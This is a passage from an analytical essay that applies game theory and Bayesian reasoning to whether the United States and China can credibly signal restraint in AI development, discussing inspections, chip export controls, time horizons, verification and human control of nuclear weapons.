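| It refuses inspectors | 0.7 | 0.97 | 24% |

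Few governments would admit inspectors, but those that will show restraint are ten times as likely to do so as those that won't, so admitting inspectors is strong evidence of restraint. A refusal to talk lowers the estimated probability of restraint a lot, while a refusal to admit inspectors lowers it only slightly, because most governments of either kind would refuse.

The assumption that talks are likely either way has some historical support. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that they led to no joint statement, specific project or new rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Both countries kept developing more powerful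 systems.

An analyst can also count the same evidence several times. In his November speech, Bessent said that the leaders of the two countries had never met so often in one year (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). If the analyst in the example treated four summits as four independent reasons to expect restraint, the estimate would rise from 30 to 54 per cent. But the summits have common causes, including the trade truce and the two leaders' wish to appear on good terms, so the later summits add little evidence once the analyst knows about the first.

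Even an act that requires a sacrifice is informative only if a racing government would have to sacrifice more than a restrained one. If it could keep its best work elsewhere, a racing government might admit inspectors to a few harmless sites with probability 0.15 instead of 0.03. The estimate would then rise to only 46 per cent.

Loosening chip controls could be evidence that the United States will cooperate, because a government determined to win the race would be reluctant to give its rival better chips. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider it in exchange for a safety pact. But American companies also want to sell the chips, so Washington might loosen the controls for commercial reasons. Trump has suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips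 in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The United States would give up little by selling old chips, so doing so would be weak evidence of restraint.

The tightening of controls in November is also ambiguous, because a government that meant to race would restrict chips, but so might one that wanted something to trade away later. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise the two governments to keep export controls out of the dialogue and limit it to sharing technical practices. This may make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also exclude one of the subjects on which a concession could reveal the most about a government's intentions.

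### How long does each expect the contest to last?

A government's plans can show how long it expects to keep dealing with its rival. Useful evidence would include official estimates of when AI will become decisive, deadlines for new weapons or laboratories, and any sign that the government believes the first state to build superintelligence would win permanently.

These estimates have to be quite precise. Suppose a government values a payoff next year at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, and thinks the AI contest has the same chance of ending each year. If it expects the contest to last three years on average, its discount factor is 0.95 × 2/3, or about 0.63. If it expects two years, its discount factor is 0.95 × 1/2, or about 0.48. Only the first is above the 0.5 that permanent restraint requires in the first prisoner's dilemma.

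The diplomatic calendar suggests a much shorter horizon. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. If cooperation depends on these two men, each government has little reason to count on rewards that would come after either leaves.

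But the rivalry continues after a truce or a presidency ends. The two states will still face each other on 11 January 2027, and officials who remain in office may keep an agreement after the leaders who made it have gone. The AI contest may also end long before the wider rivalry. A government that expects to trade with its rival for another fifty years may still think that AI will determine within five years who has military control.

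China's effort to build its own chip industry is better evidence that it expects a long contest, because new factories take years to repay their cost. Trump's remark about selling Blackwell chips later, if serious, suggests that he expects one too, because he would be assuming that newer chips will still matter in two or three years. Neither inference is strong. China would also want its own chips if it simply expected more American sanctions.

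### What can each side observe?

Evidence that a government could notice cheating would include inspection rights, satellite images of new data centres, and successful tests of methods for checking what the chips in them are doing. An analyst would want to know how long a large training run could stay hidden from the other government.

The measures agreed in September do not provide this kind of monitoring. The incident channel carries only what a government decides to report. If Beijing sends no message, Washington cannot tell whether nothing happened, Beijing did not consider what happened an incident, or Beijing is hiding an incident. Exchanges on testing would show each side how the other checks its models, but a laboratory can describe its tests accurately without revealing what it has built.

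The channel could still help an existing agreement survive accidents. Tsinghua CISS, an international security research center in Beijing, warns that governments could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. Suppose an agreement has a 10 per cent chance each year of collapsing because one side mistakes an accident for cheating. It would last ten years on average, or twenty if explanations through the channel prevented half of these collapses. This only works if the recipient can check the explanation, since a cheat would also describe its conduct as an accident.

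The people a government assigns to the talks are also evidence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the United States and China both need institutions that can define risk thresholds and evaluate what AI systems can do. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, partly because of what went wrong in Geneva. In September, the two countries discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later appointing permanent teams of specialists with access to each other's test results would be a better sign of cooperation than another meeting of leaders.

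Outsiders can easily underestimate what governments see, because intelligence services hide their best methods. Outsiders can also overestimate it. A satellite can photograph a data centre and measure its heat output, but the computers inside could be running a weapons program or an ordinary shopping service.

### Which limit would both governments recognise?

Human control over the use of nuclear weapons is the best publicly documented candidate for a focal point. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their official accounts of the meeting. The limit is simple and, like the ban on poison gas, it distinguishes between two kinds of conduct rather than setting a permitted amount.

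Since then, in Washington and again in Shenzhen, Xi has called for human control of AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks mentions this agreement. The phrase's recurrence under two American presidents is still useful evidence, because a later analyst could use it to show that people were already discussing this limit before anyone knew whether states would keep to it.

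The meaning of human control is less clear outside the decision to launch. Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so it says the two countries need to agree on red lines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has thirty seconds to approve an attack plan written by AI is involved in the decision but may not control it. If one government counts this as human control and the other doesn't, the first could think it was respecting the limit while the second saw a violation.

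If neither government would ever let a machine launch its missiles, each would keep to the nuclear limit without any agreement, and its restraint would be weak evidence of trust. A state could also comply fully with the limit while developing AI at full speed. Restraining development would require a separate limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for a training run or a ban on releasing models that have failed certain tests, and the September agreement contains neither of these.

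Governments can agree on wording and still expect different things from it. After the May summit, both governments announced a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented it as a set of practical deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the relationship. In September, their two texts included almost the same sentence about strategic stability, which shows that their negotiators had agreed on the words. To find out whether they had also agreed on the meaning, an analyst could ask officials in each country separately whether the officer with thirty seconds to decide would be keeping to the limit.
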